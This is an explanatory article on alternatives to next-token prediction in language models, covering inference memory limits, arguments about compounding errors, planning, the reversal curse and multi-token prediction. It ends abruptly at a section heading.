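# Alternatives to next-token prediction in language models, and their trade-offs

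## What next-token prediction is, and which parts of it can be changed

Nearly every large language model in wide use, including GPT, Claude and Llama, writes by next-token prediction. A neural network takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. Such models are called autoregressive, meaning that each step depends on what the earlier steps produced. Researchers have proposed a range of alternatives, most of which keep much of this procedure, and companies have begun to release models built on some of them.

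### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. Words in other languages are often split into more pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the standard design, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position use information from the positions before it, and a further step transforms the result. A position's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, and one run through the whole stack is a forward pass. Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized open model from 2023, has 40 layers, hidden states of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000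 tokens.

The network's final layer converts the last position's hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

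### The chain rule, on three tokens

These one-step probabilities add up to a probability for a whole text through the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, "chase" 0.1 after "Dogs", and "cats" 0.5 after "Dogs chase". Then the probability of "Dogs chase cats" is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001.

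The chain rule is exact, and it holds for any order of the words. One could start with the probability that "cats" is the third word, multiply it by the probability that "Dogs" is the first word given "cats", and then multiply by the probability of "chase" given both. A perfect model would again give 0.001. Generating text from left to right is therefore a choice, though a convenient one, as the section on memory below explains.

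### Training and sampling

Training adjusts the network's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, so that the true next token gets a higher probability. The penalty at each position, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. For the three tokens above, the losses are 3.91, 2.30 and 0.69, with a mean of 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, here exactly 10, which is the same as if the model had given equal probability to ten tokens at each position. Lower perplexity is better, but two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models split the same text into the same tokens.

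In training, a method called teacher forcing has the model predict each token from the true preceding tokens, even when its own earlier predictions were wrong. If the text begins "Dogs chase" and the model predicted "bark" after "Dogs", its next prediction would still start from "Dogs chase". Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. Some researchers attribute planning failures to teacher forcing, because a model generating text has to continue from its own output instead.

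Teacher forcing has a large practical advantage, however. Because the whole text is available from the start, a transformer can compute its predictions for every position in a single forward pass. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore yields about 1,000 training signals per pass. The essay *Continuous diffusion language models* credits this combination of a sequential model and parallel training for how the approach has scaled. Any alternative has to compete on training efficiency as well as text quality.

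To generate text, a model also needs a rule for picking each token. Always taking the most probable one gives generic and repetitive text. Drawing tokens strictly by their probabilities can derail a sentence, because the many improbable tokens together are probable enough to turn up regularly. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

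### Why a single user waits on memory

Training can process the tokens of a text in parallel, but a model has to generate them one at a time, because it needs token 499 as input to predict token 500. Each new token requires its own forward pass, and each pass has to move the model's parameters (its weights) from memory to the processor again.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how fast a model with 70 billion parameters can generate text for one user. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. Reading them from memory at 2 terabytes a second takes 70 milliseconds per token, which limits output to 14.3 tokens a second. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, or one per byte read, but the chip could do 156 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. The processor is therefore idle 99.4% of the time.

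Hardware has been moving in the wrong direction for this. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening.

One remedy, the KV cache, is already universal. In each layer, attention uses two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. In a left-to-right model, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so these vectors never change and the server can store them instead of recomputing them at every step. Models that let every position attend to every other lack this advantage, because a change at any position can alter the stored vectors at all the others.

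The cache also takes up memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts it at 6.7 gigabytes for Llama 2 13B with 8,192 tokens of text, on top of 26 gigabytes of weights. Newer models store less per token but handle longer texts. For Llama 3.1 70B, *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives about 160 kilobytes per token, which still comes to 20 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. The processor has to fetch the whole cache, along with the weights, for every new token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) therefore concludes that moving bytes, rather than arithmetic, limits text generation.

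Servers fill the idle time by batching, that is, by advancing many users' texts in the same pass so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* states that a step takes nearly as long for one user as for 256. That is fair for the weights but too generous once the texts grow long, because each user brings a separate cache. The minimum time per step is

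(size of the weights + number of users × size of one cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

as long as memory, and not arithmetic, is the limit. For Llama 2 13B on eight of Google's chips, with 8,192 tokens per user, How To Scale Your Model calculates 5 milliseconds for one user and 20 for sixteen. Total output rises from about 200 tokens a second to 788, while each user's share falls to about 49. With a cache one fifth the size, the step for sixteen users would take only 7 milliseconds.

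Batching more users together eventually stops increasing total output. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) describes total output for short texts as growing almost in proportion to the number of users until the arithmetic units are full, then staying flat. This matters for nearly every alternative meant to be faster. A method that does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights uses capacity that would sit idle with a single user, but on a busy server, other users may already be using much of that capacity.

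### Chain of thought

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because every token goes through the same number of layers, whether it is a comma or the result of a long multiplication, which limits how many sequential steps of computation a single forward pass can do. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. People can usually read the chain of thought too, which makes it useful for oversight.

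The model generates this reasoning one token at a time. At 14.3 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning delay the answer by three and a half minutes. Ma and Patterson list such reasoning among the trends that make models harder to serve, because it lengthens the wait and enlarges the cache.

### The choices inside the phrase

"Next-token prediction" thus refers to several design decisions, and a designer can change one without changing the others. The term also covers both training and generating text, and a model can do these differently. Some models learn to predict several tokens ahead but still generate text one token at a time.

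The wait on memory is the obvious reason to generate more than one token per step. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes the standard version, in which each new token depends on the earlier text but not on the other tokens from the same step. This version therefore loses dependencies between those tokens that the chain rule keeps.

The order in which a model writes tokens is separate from the number it writes per step. A model could write one token per step and still place it anywhere in the text, which would help with filling a gap between two existing passages. Whether the model can later change a token is also a separate property. IESL's *diffusion/denoising LLMs*, the page of a working group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, lists flexible order, gaps of any length and the revision of earlier decisions as separate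 aims. Diffusion models write by repairing a damaged draft, but not all of them can revise their earlier choices. Google explains that basic masked diffusion fills hidden positions in parallel but cannot change them afterwards, whereas uniform-state diffusion, which starts from random tokens, can replace a token that no longer fits. An ordinary autoregressive model can add a correction further on, but the mistake stays in the text and in the input for every later token.

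Two more choices, unit and space, are easy to confuse. The unit is how much text one prediction covers, such as a token, a chunk of several tokens, or a sentence. The space is the form in which a result passes from one step to the next, either a symbol or a vector. All these networks compute with vectors internally, as *Continuous diffusion language models* points out, so the space concerns only what passes between steps. In Llama 2 13B, the final layer produces a vector of 5,120 numbers, and drawing a token reduces it to one choice among 32,000, about 15 bits. Only that token is fed back into the first layer, though later tokens can still attend to the cached keys and values of earlier positions at each layer.

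The last choice is how much computation the model does between outputs. Chain of thought adds computation by generating more tokens. Other designs run some of the layers several times, or feed hidden states back into the model, without generating tokens in between.

The table compares the main alternatives on these six choices. A dash means the choice is the same as in the first row. The entries describe basic versions, and actual systems often mix them.

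| Approach | Tokens per step | Order | Unit | Space between steps | Can revise earlier output | Computation between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | one | left to right | token | symbols | no | one forward pass |
| Multi-token prediction | several | – | – | – | – | one pass for several tokens |
| Masked diffusion | several | any | – | – | – | several passes per draft |
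| Uniform-state diffusion | several | any | – | – | yes | several passes per draft |
| Block diffusion | several | blocks left to right, any order inside | – | – | at most inside the current block | several passes per block |
| Continuous diffusion | all, at the end | all positions together | – | vectors | yes, until the end | several passes per draft |
| Chunk or sentence vectors | a chunk or sentence | – | chunk or sentence | usually vectors | – | varies, plus decoding into text |
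| Energy-based models | often a whole text | any | often a whole text | either | yes, if a search edits the candidate | repeated scoring |
| Continuous thought | – | – | – | vectors while reasoning, symbols in the answer | – | extra passes without written tokens |
| Looped transformer | – | – | – | – | – | some layers run several times |

Continuous thought and looped transformers change the computation before the output step, but they still produce the answer one token at a time, from left to right. The other approaches change the output itself, except for multi-token prediction when it is used only as a training aid.

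### The five families of Wyatt, Joshi and Salim

Wyatt and colleagues instead divide the literature by each method's main idea. Their first family is multi-token prediction. The second, plan-then-generate, plans the whole text and then writes the tokens using that plan. In their formula, the generator still follows the chain rule from left to right, with the plan as an added condition, so the output step is unchanged. The third, latent reasoning, moves the step-by-step process into vectors. The fourth, which they call continuous generation, starts with a rough version of the entire output and refines it. This family includes diffusion, energy-based models and flow matching, a relative of diffusion that follows a fixed path from noise to text.

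The scheme is useful, though Wyatt and colleagues concede that its categories are not sharply separated. It has two drawbacks for judging trade-offs. Its latent reasoning category groups looped transformers, which don't change what the model outputs, with models that do change it by predicting a vector for the next sentence. Its "continuous" generation category includes masked diffusion, which passes discrete symbols from one step to the next.

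The fifth family, non-transformer architectures, is the hardest to defend as an alternative. It covers recurrent networks, state space models such as Mamba, and joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The first two replace attention over all earlier tokens with a running summary. Processing time then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square, which saves time on long documents. But Jurafsky and Martin note that recurrent networks and state space models, like transformers, end by producing a score for every token in the vocabulary. Developers usually train them with the same loss and sample from them in the same loop, so a language model built on Mamba is usually still a next-token predictor. Wyatt and colleagues exclude more efficient forms of attention because these still work within next-token prediction, and the same criterion would exclude Mamba.

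JEPAs change the target by learning to predict the vector that represents a missing or paired piece of data, rather than the piece itself. They need a separate decoder to generate text. They can also be used with transformers. LLM-JEPA, the version for language models that Wyatt and colleagues describe, adds its objective to the training of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are both transformers.

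## The arguments that next-token prediction is limited

Critics of next-token prediction make four main arguments: errors compound as a text grows, teacher forcing stops a model from learning to look ahead, models store facts in only one direction, and they cannot plan.

All four arguments face the same reply. By the chain rule, any probability distribution over texts equals a product of next-token probabilities, even if a careful planner wrote the texts. In principle, then, a next-token predictor can write anything another kind of model can. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this defence but point out that it covers only what a model can express. The arguments therefore have to be about learning and computation: training may not find the right probabilities, and a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to compute them in one pass.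 The complexity-theory version of this second limit is discussed with energy-based models.

Always picking the most likely next token can miss the most likely text. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. Two equally likely tokens can follow "A", while one token follows "B" with probability 0.9. Picking the top token each time gives a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but the most likely text starts with "B" and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Wyatt and colleagues write that the chain rule can break down in such cases, but the problem comes from always picking the top token. The model's probabilities are correct throughout, and sampling from them would produce each text as often as it should appear.

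### Compounding errors

The best-known argument comes from the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. The chance of being right halves about every 69 tokens. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

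The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the second. His slides for a New York University seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption.

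The share of answers that are entirely correct depends heavily on how errors are distributed across answers. Suppose a model misinterprets one question in ten and gets 10% of its tokens wrong on those questions, but makes no errors on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per token, yet about 90% of its 1,000-token answers are entirely correct, and longer answers do no worse.

A model's ability to recover from errors matters just as much. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off track, returns with probability 0.1. As the text gets longer, the share of time it is on track levels off at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. This is the relevant figure if only the final result has to be right. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that allows for recovery fits real success rates better than LeCun's, particularly when a program such as a proof checker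 lets the system retry a failed step, but reports no results.

LeCun's argument assumes that a text cannot return to the set of correct answers once it has left. This is true by definition if leaving means that no correct answer can still be reached. But then the error rate e covers only fatal errors, not mistakes that the model later corrects in writing, and the argument gives no reason to think that fatal errors occur once in 100 tokens. The formula applies best where the output has to be exact and leaves no room for corrections, such as a bare list of moves.

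Even there, the per-token error rate e can be tiny. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer to write out paths through a graph, gave it the first step, and measured how often it got all the rest right. Its accuracy fell exponentially with path length, as the formula predicts, but so slowly that it hardly changed even on paths of length 40.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, provide a more careful theory. They measure error as the squared Hellinger distance, a standard gap between two probability distributions, taken over whole texts. Their analysis has two cases. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, an earlier theorem bounds the error of next-token training by

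2 × log(number of candidate models ÷ δ) ÷ number of training texts

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the texts does not appear. More data therefore reduces the error for long texts as well as short ones, even though the model generates them one token at a time.

Real models can't match all human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this case, error can grow with the length of the text. If the best available model has an error of ε², next-token training may select one whose error is on the order of ε² × H, where H is the number of tokens. For ε² = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, that is around 0.1, ignoring constants. They also prove that no training objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this growth in the worst case. A different estimator can, but it is impractical to compute. For a simplified class of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much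 better, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

This supports a weaker claim than LeCun's. The guaranteed error grows in proportion to length, which is far milder than exponential collapse, and it comes from a mismatch between the model and the data. It is also a worst case, and the proofs do not show how close ordinary language models come to it.

### The step that teacher forcing hides

Bachmann and Nagarajan regard compounding error as a failure to carry out a plan. A model may know the right route but make a mistake while writing it, and a program that checks each step and backtracks could then correct the mistake. They are more worried about models that never learn the plan. The true earlier tokens that teacher forcing supplies can reveal so much of the answer that the model doesn't have to learn the hard part.

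Their test case is the path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead out from one central node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

```
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model receives the nine connections in shuffled order (9→1, 10→6, 8→2 and so on), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. It has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. The easy method is to begin at 7 and trace the connections back through 2 to 8.

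Under teacher forcing, the model can predict most of the path without doing that. Given "4, 8", it only has to look up the one connection out of 8, which leads to 2. The same kind of look-up then takes it from 2 to 7. Neither step requires knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

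Choosing 8 over 9 and 5 is the only hard step. Once the model has learned the look-up, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace a path backwards. It has to learn the whole procedure from the first node alone, and training doesn't reward it until every backward step is right. If each of four steps could be any of ten operations, there are 10,000 combinations to search and only one works.

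The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, got entirely right after training on 200,000 examples. Path lengths include the start.

| Graph | Random choice of arm | Standard training | Answer reversed | All nodes predicted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
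| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Models trained the standard way did about as well as choosing an arm at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave their models a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, which confirms that they had learned the look-up. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way.

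Reversing the answer to 7, 2, 8, 4 solved the task, because every step then becomes a look-up. The model was still predicting one token at a time, so the original order had caused the difficulty. (Sudoku, discussed with the problems of controlling output, raises a similar question of order.) The last column shows results for "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so that the model must predict every node from the graph alone. This removes the cheat but is hard to optimise. GPT-2 Large failed on the two most demanding graphs, and a smaller transformer trained from scratch succeeded only on the simplest one.

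Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it still scored at about chance level. The cheat therefore does harm by removing the training signal that the later nodes could have provided, not by making the first step harder.

Other researchers have reproduced the failure, including in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), but they disagree about what it implies. In the 2024 study, Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and in order, and put the question before the graph. Small next-token models then learned the task in every trial, with up to five arms. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund kept the connections shuffled but hid or replaced some of the answer tokens during training. Models could then learn the task too, though less reliably as the graphs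 grew. Frydenlund calls the broader claim against next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

That seems right about the broad claim. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that they have not shown the failure in very large models, and that it may not extend to ordinary text. But Frydenlund's fixes work by making the training signal more useful, which supports the narrower claim that plain teacher forcing can waste that signal.

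Predicting further ahead is another way to improve the training signal. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms of five nodes in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they added. Training the models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples, although the models still wrote their answers one token at a time.

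Huang and colleagues then tried a tree that branches at every step, so that the previous node no longer reveals the next. Next-token training improved with more data, but models trained to predict several tokens still did better in most settings, so the cheat is only part of the explanation. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a set of conditions, accuracy was 10% with next-token training and 87% when the model was trained to predict seven tokens ahead.

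Training a model to predict several tokens at once does not always help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained to predict four tokens at once failed on a graph with five arms of length five. The only method that solved it trained the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on every path-star graph tested, after adding a training objective in which the model predicts its own next hidden state.

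### From a wrong path to unoriginal output

The path-star task has one right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to tasks with many right answers, where a good model should produce varied answers that are not in its training data.

In Nagarajan and colleagues' simplest task, the model learns a hidden set of parents and children from examples, then has to generate new triplets in the order child, child, parent. The natural method is to choose a parent first, then two of its children. But teacher forcing reveals both children before the model predicts the parent, which makes the parent trivial to predict. The model then has to learn directly which children go together. With n children per parent, they estimate that this takes about n times as much data as the natural method.

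Putting the parent first would remove the difficulty. The other three tasks have no order that does this. One of them requires three nodes that are all connected to one another, so each choice depends on the other two.

Each model's score was the share of its outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, teacherless training raised this score nearly fivefold on the two tasks that draw on a memorised graph. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. At that size, teacherless training helped little or not at all. The next-token models lost most of their points by repeating training examples.

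Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as inefficient use of data and expect the gap to shrink with larger training sets. The path-star failure, by contrast, is close to total. They also raised the score considerably while keeping next-token training, by attaching a random string to the front of each training example and a new one when generating. The gain came from more varied output, not from less repetition of training examples. On news summaries, their test closest to ordinary writing, larger models trained without a teacher were only slightly more varied than next-token models at the same quality. So there is little evidence yet that next-token training limits originality in practice.

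### The reversal curse

A model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer questions that go from B to A. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When asked for the name that matched a description, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen with the description first, but 0% of the time for facts it had seen only with the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

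A similar gap appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this test as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4 had trained on. They also note that a model can easily reverse a fact given in its prompt. The problem is therefore in recalling what the model learned in training, not in the logic.

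The training objective can explain why a model that predicts B from A may fail to predict A from B. A sentence with A before B trains the model only in the first direction. The two probabilities would be linked in a perfectly consistent model, but next-token training does not enforce the link.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also supports the argument that next-token prediction is limited. It reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

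Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found a remedy that keeps next-token prediction. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better than standard models on reversal tasks when both used the same amount of computation, and also beat them on ordinary tasks when both had the same amount of original text. The curse therefore comes from training in only one direction, and fixing it doesn't require a model that writes several tokens at once.

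Diffusion models aren't restricted to predicting text from left to right. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, learned to recover hidden tokens from the text on both sides of them. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues gave LLaDA and GPT-4o lines from well-known Chinese poems and asked for either the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o scored about 83% on next lines and 34% on previous lines, while LLaDA scored roughly 50% and a little over 40%.

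LLaDA's forward and backward scores are much closer together than GPT-4o's, as the explanation predicts, but in large part because its forward score is low. It beats GPT-4o only modestly on the backward task, and GPT-4o has the higher average across both directions. The models also differ in size and training data, so the test can't isolate the effect of diffusion.

### Whether next-token models plan

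LeCun also writes in his slides that autoregressive models "can't plan their answer". Writing one token at a time does not rule out planning, since a model could select a later word internally before writing the earlier ones.

*Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that models trained on next-token prediction also encode information about later tokens. It studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. According to Wyatt and colleagues, simple linear predictors could identify tokens two or three places ahead from a single hidden state in the middle layers. Wyatt and colleagues take this as proof of multi-step plans, which is too strong, because a hidden state that predicts "York" and "City" after "New" may only reflect a familiar phrase.

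Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) has better evidence that a model can choose the last word of a line first and fit the rest of the line to it, because the researchers changed the supposed plan and watched the text change. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, they found internal features that stood for "rabbit" and "habit", and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the line end in "habit" instead, and inserting a feature for "green" made the model write a different line that led up to "green".

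Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, returned to star graphs to test how far ahead models can plan. They asked for only the first node, with no written reasoning, and counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance, a generous standard. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. That agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, because their shortest arms had four nodes after the start.

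Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B managed five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt.

Models are limited partly by their ability to discover the method. Models that learned on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. When they taught models to write out the backward search as a chain of thought, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

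This last result also answers another of LeCun's objections, that these models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. The number is constant for each token, but the total grows with the length of the chain of thought.

In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed out that models solve mathematical olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Results in 2026 went well beyond olympiad problems, to research conjectures. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence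 Tao thought brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Models that emit one token at a time produced these results, so such models can plan, and their long answers need not collapse. The results do not show that next-token prediction is the most efficient way to produce these abilities. A model that needs to write thousands of tokens to search for an answer uses time and memory for each one, and a different training objective might teach it to search with fewer.

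## Predicting several tokens at once

Of the alternatives, multi-token prediction changes the standard method the least. The network still processes text from left to right, but at each position it learns to predict several future tokens instead of one. Developers use it to improve what a model learns during training, to speed up generation afterwards, or both.

### Extra heads on a shared network

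In *ProphetNet*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained a model for tasks such as summarisation to predict each of the next n tokens from the same earlier text. Wyatt and colleagues credit ProphetNet with popularising the approach, although *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) traces it to a 2018 method for faster generation. ProphetNet has an extra attention stream for each future token. These streams share the main network's parameters, so Qi and colleagues could switch them off after training and generate one token at a time. On news summaries, predicting two tokens raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, from 39.06 to 39.59. Predicting three raised it only to 39.67, so they chose two.

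*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to GPT-style models. A shared trunk of layers computes one hidden state per position. Several output heads, each a single transformer layer, then convert that state into probabilities for the token one place ahead, two places ahead and so on. The training loss is the sum of the heads' cross-entropy losses. To keep the comparison fair, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the trunk for every head they added. Training with four heads still took 7% to 22% longer, which they attribute to an avoidable inefficiency in their code.

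In that design, each head predicts its token without using the other heads' choices. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes modules that run in sequence instead. The first module takes the main model's hidden state at a position, combines it with the input vector of the next token, and passes the result through one transformer block to predict the token after that. A second module would do the same with the first module's output and one more token. Each prediction therefore depends on all the tokens before it, as in the chain rule. DeepSeek tested the method with a single module.

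The drawback is that some teacher forcing returns, because the module receives the true intervening token during training. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) warns that a model given such tokens can rely on them, so its hidden state no longer has to encode a plan. On the path-star graph, for instance, a DeepSeek-style module predicting the second node would receive the first node as input and could use the same look-up that caused ordinary training to fail.

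### What the extra targets do for quality

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on computer code. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved at the first attempt on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

| Parameters | Trained to predict 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
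| 3 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

The two smallest models got worse, especially with four heads, and the larger ones improved. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect this is why researchers had largely overlooked the method.

They attribute the gains to choice points, which are tokens that are hard to predict and determine what follows. Suppose a model predicts three tokens at a time, and token A is a choice point that settles the next two, B and C. The three positions before A all predict A, two of them also predict B, and one also predicts C. The choice therefore appears in six loss terms, while an ordinary token appears in three. If the model predicts n tokens at a time, the counts are n(n + 1)/2 and n. Next-token training counts both kinds of token once.

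The results on ordinary language were weaker. For models with 7 billion parameters, predicting two tokens made no difference on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four lowered scores slightly. Summaries improved a little. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two-token model scored higher than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but lower after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra targets help a model learn a skill from limited data, then hinder it once it has the skill.

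DeepSeek ran its own comparison on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It removed the extra module before testing, so any gain came from the module's effect on training.

| Test | 15.7 billion parameters, without → with | 228.7 billion parameters, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 35.8 → 36.8 | 61.6 → 62.2 |
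| GSM8K (maths) | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |

Most scores rose, but the most striking gain, 9 points on HumanEval for the larger model, deserves caution. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain means the model solved about 15 more, and it barely improved on MBPP. The two larger models in the comparison also trained on 540 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 itself trained on 14.8 trillion, so the comparison would not show whether the benefit fades with more data, as it did on GSM8K for Gloeckle and colleagues.

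Teoh found that adding three DeepSeek-style modules to small models made next-token prediction worse at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. At the largest size, perplexity rose from 10.57 to 10.89. After further training on maths and code, the largest model with the modules did better than the one without them on GSM8K and HumanEval but worse on a set of harder maths problems. Training with the modules also processed 21% fewer tokens per second.

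Some of the damage probably came from the weight Teoh put on the extra losses. Together they counted as much as the next-token loss, whereas DeepSeek weighted its extra losses at 0.3 and later 0.1. In DeepSeek's comparison, the models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

Teoh also shows that the training signal for an extra head has two parts. One pulls the head towards the prediction the model makes later, once it has seen the intervening tokens. The other is the gap between that later prediction and the actual token, which is much noisier but makes up about 80% of the signal that reaches the shared network. Removing this second part lowered the 1.2-billion-parameter model's perplexity to 10.74 and raised its average accuracy on standard tests to 57.3%, compared with 56.8% for both ordinary next-token and multi-token training.

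### Why tokens drawn together can clash

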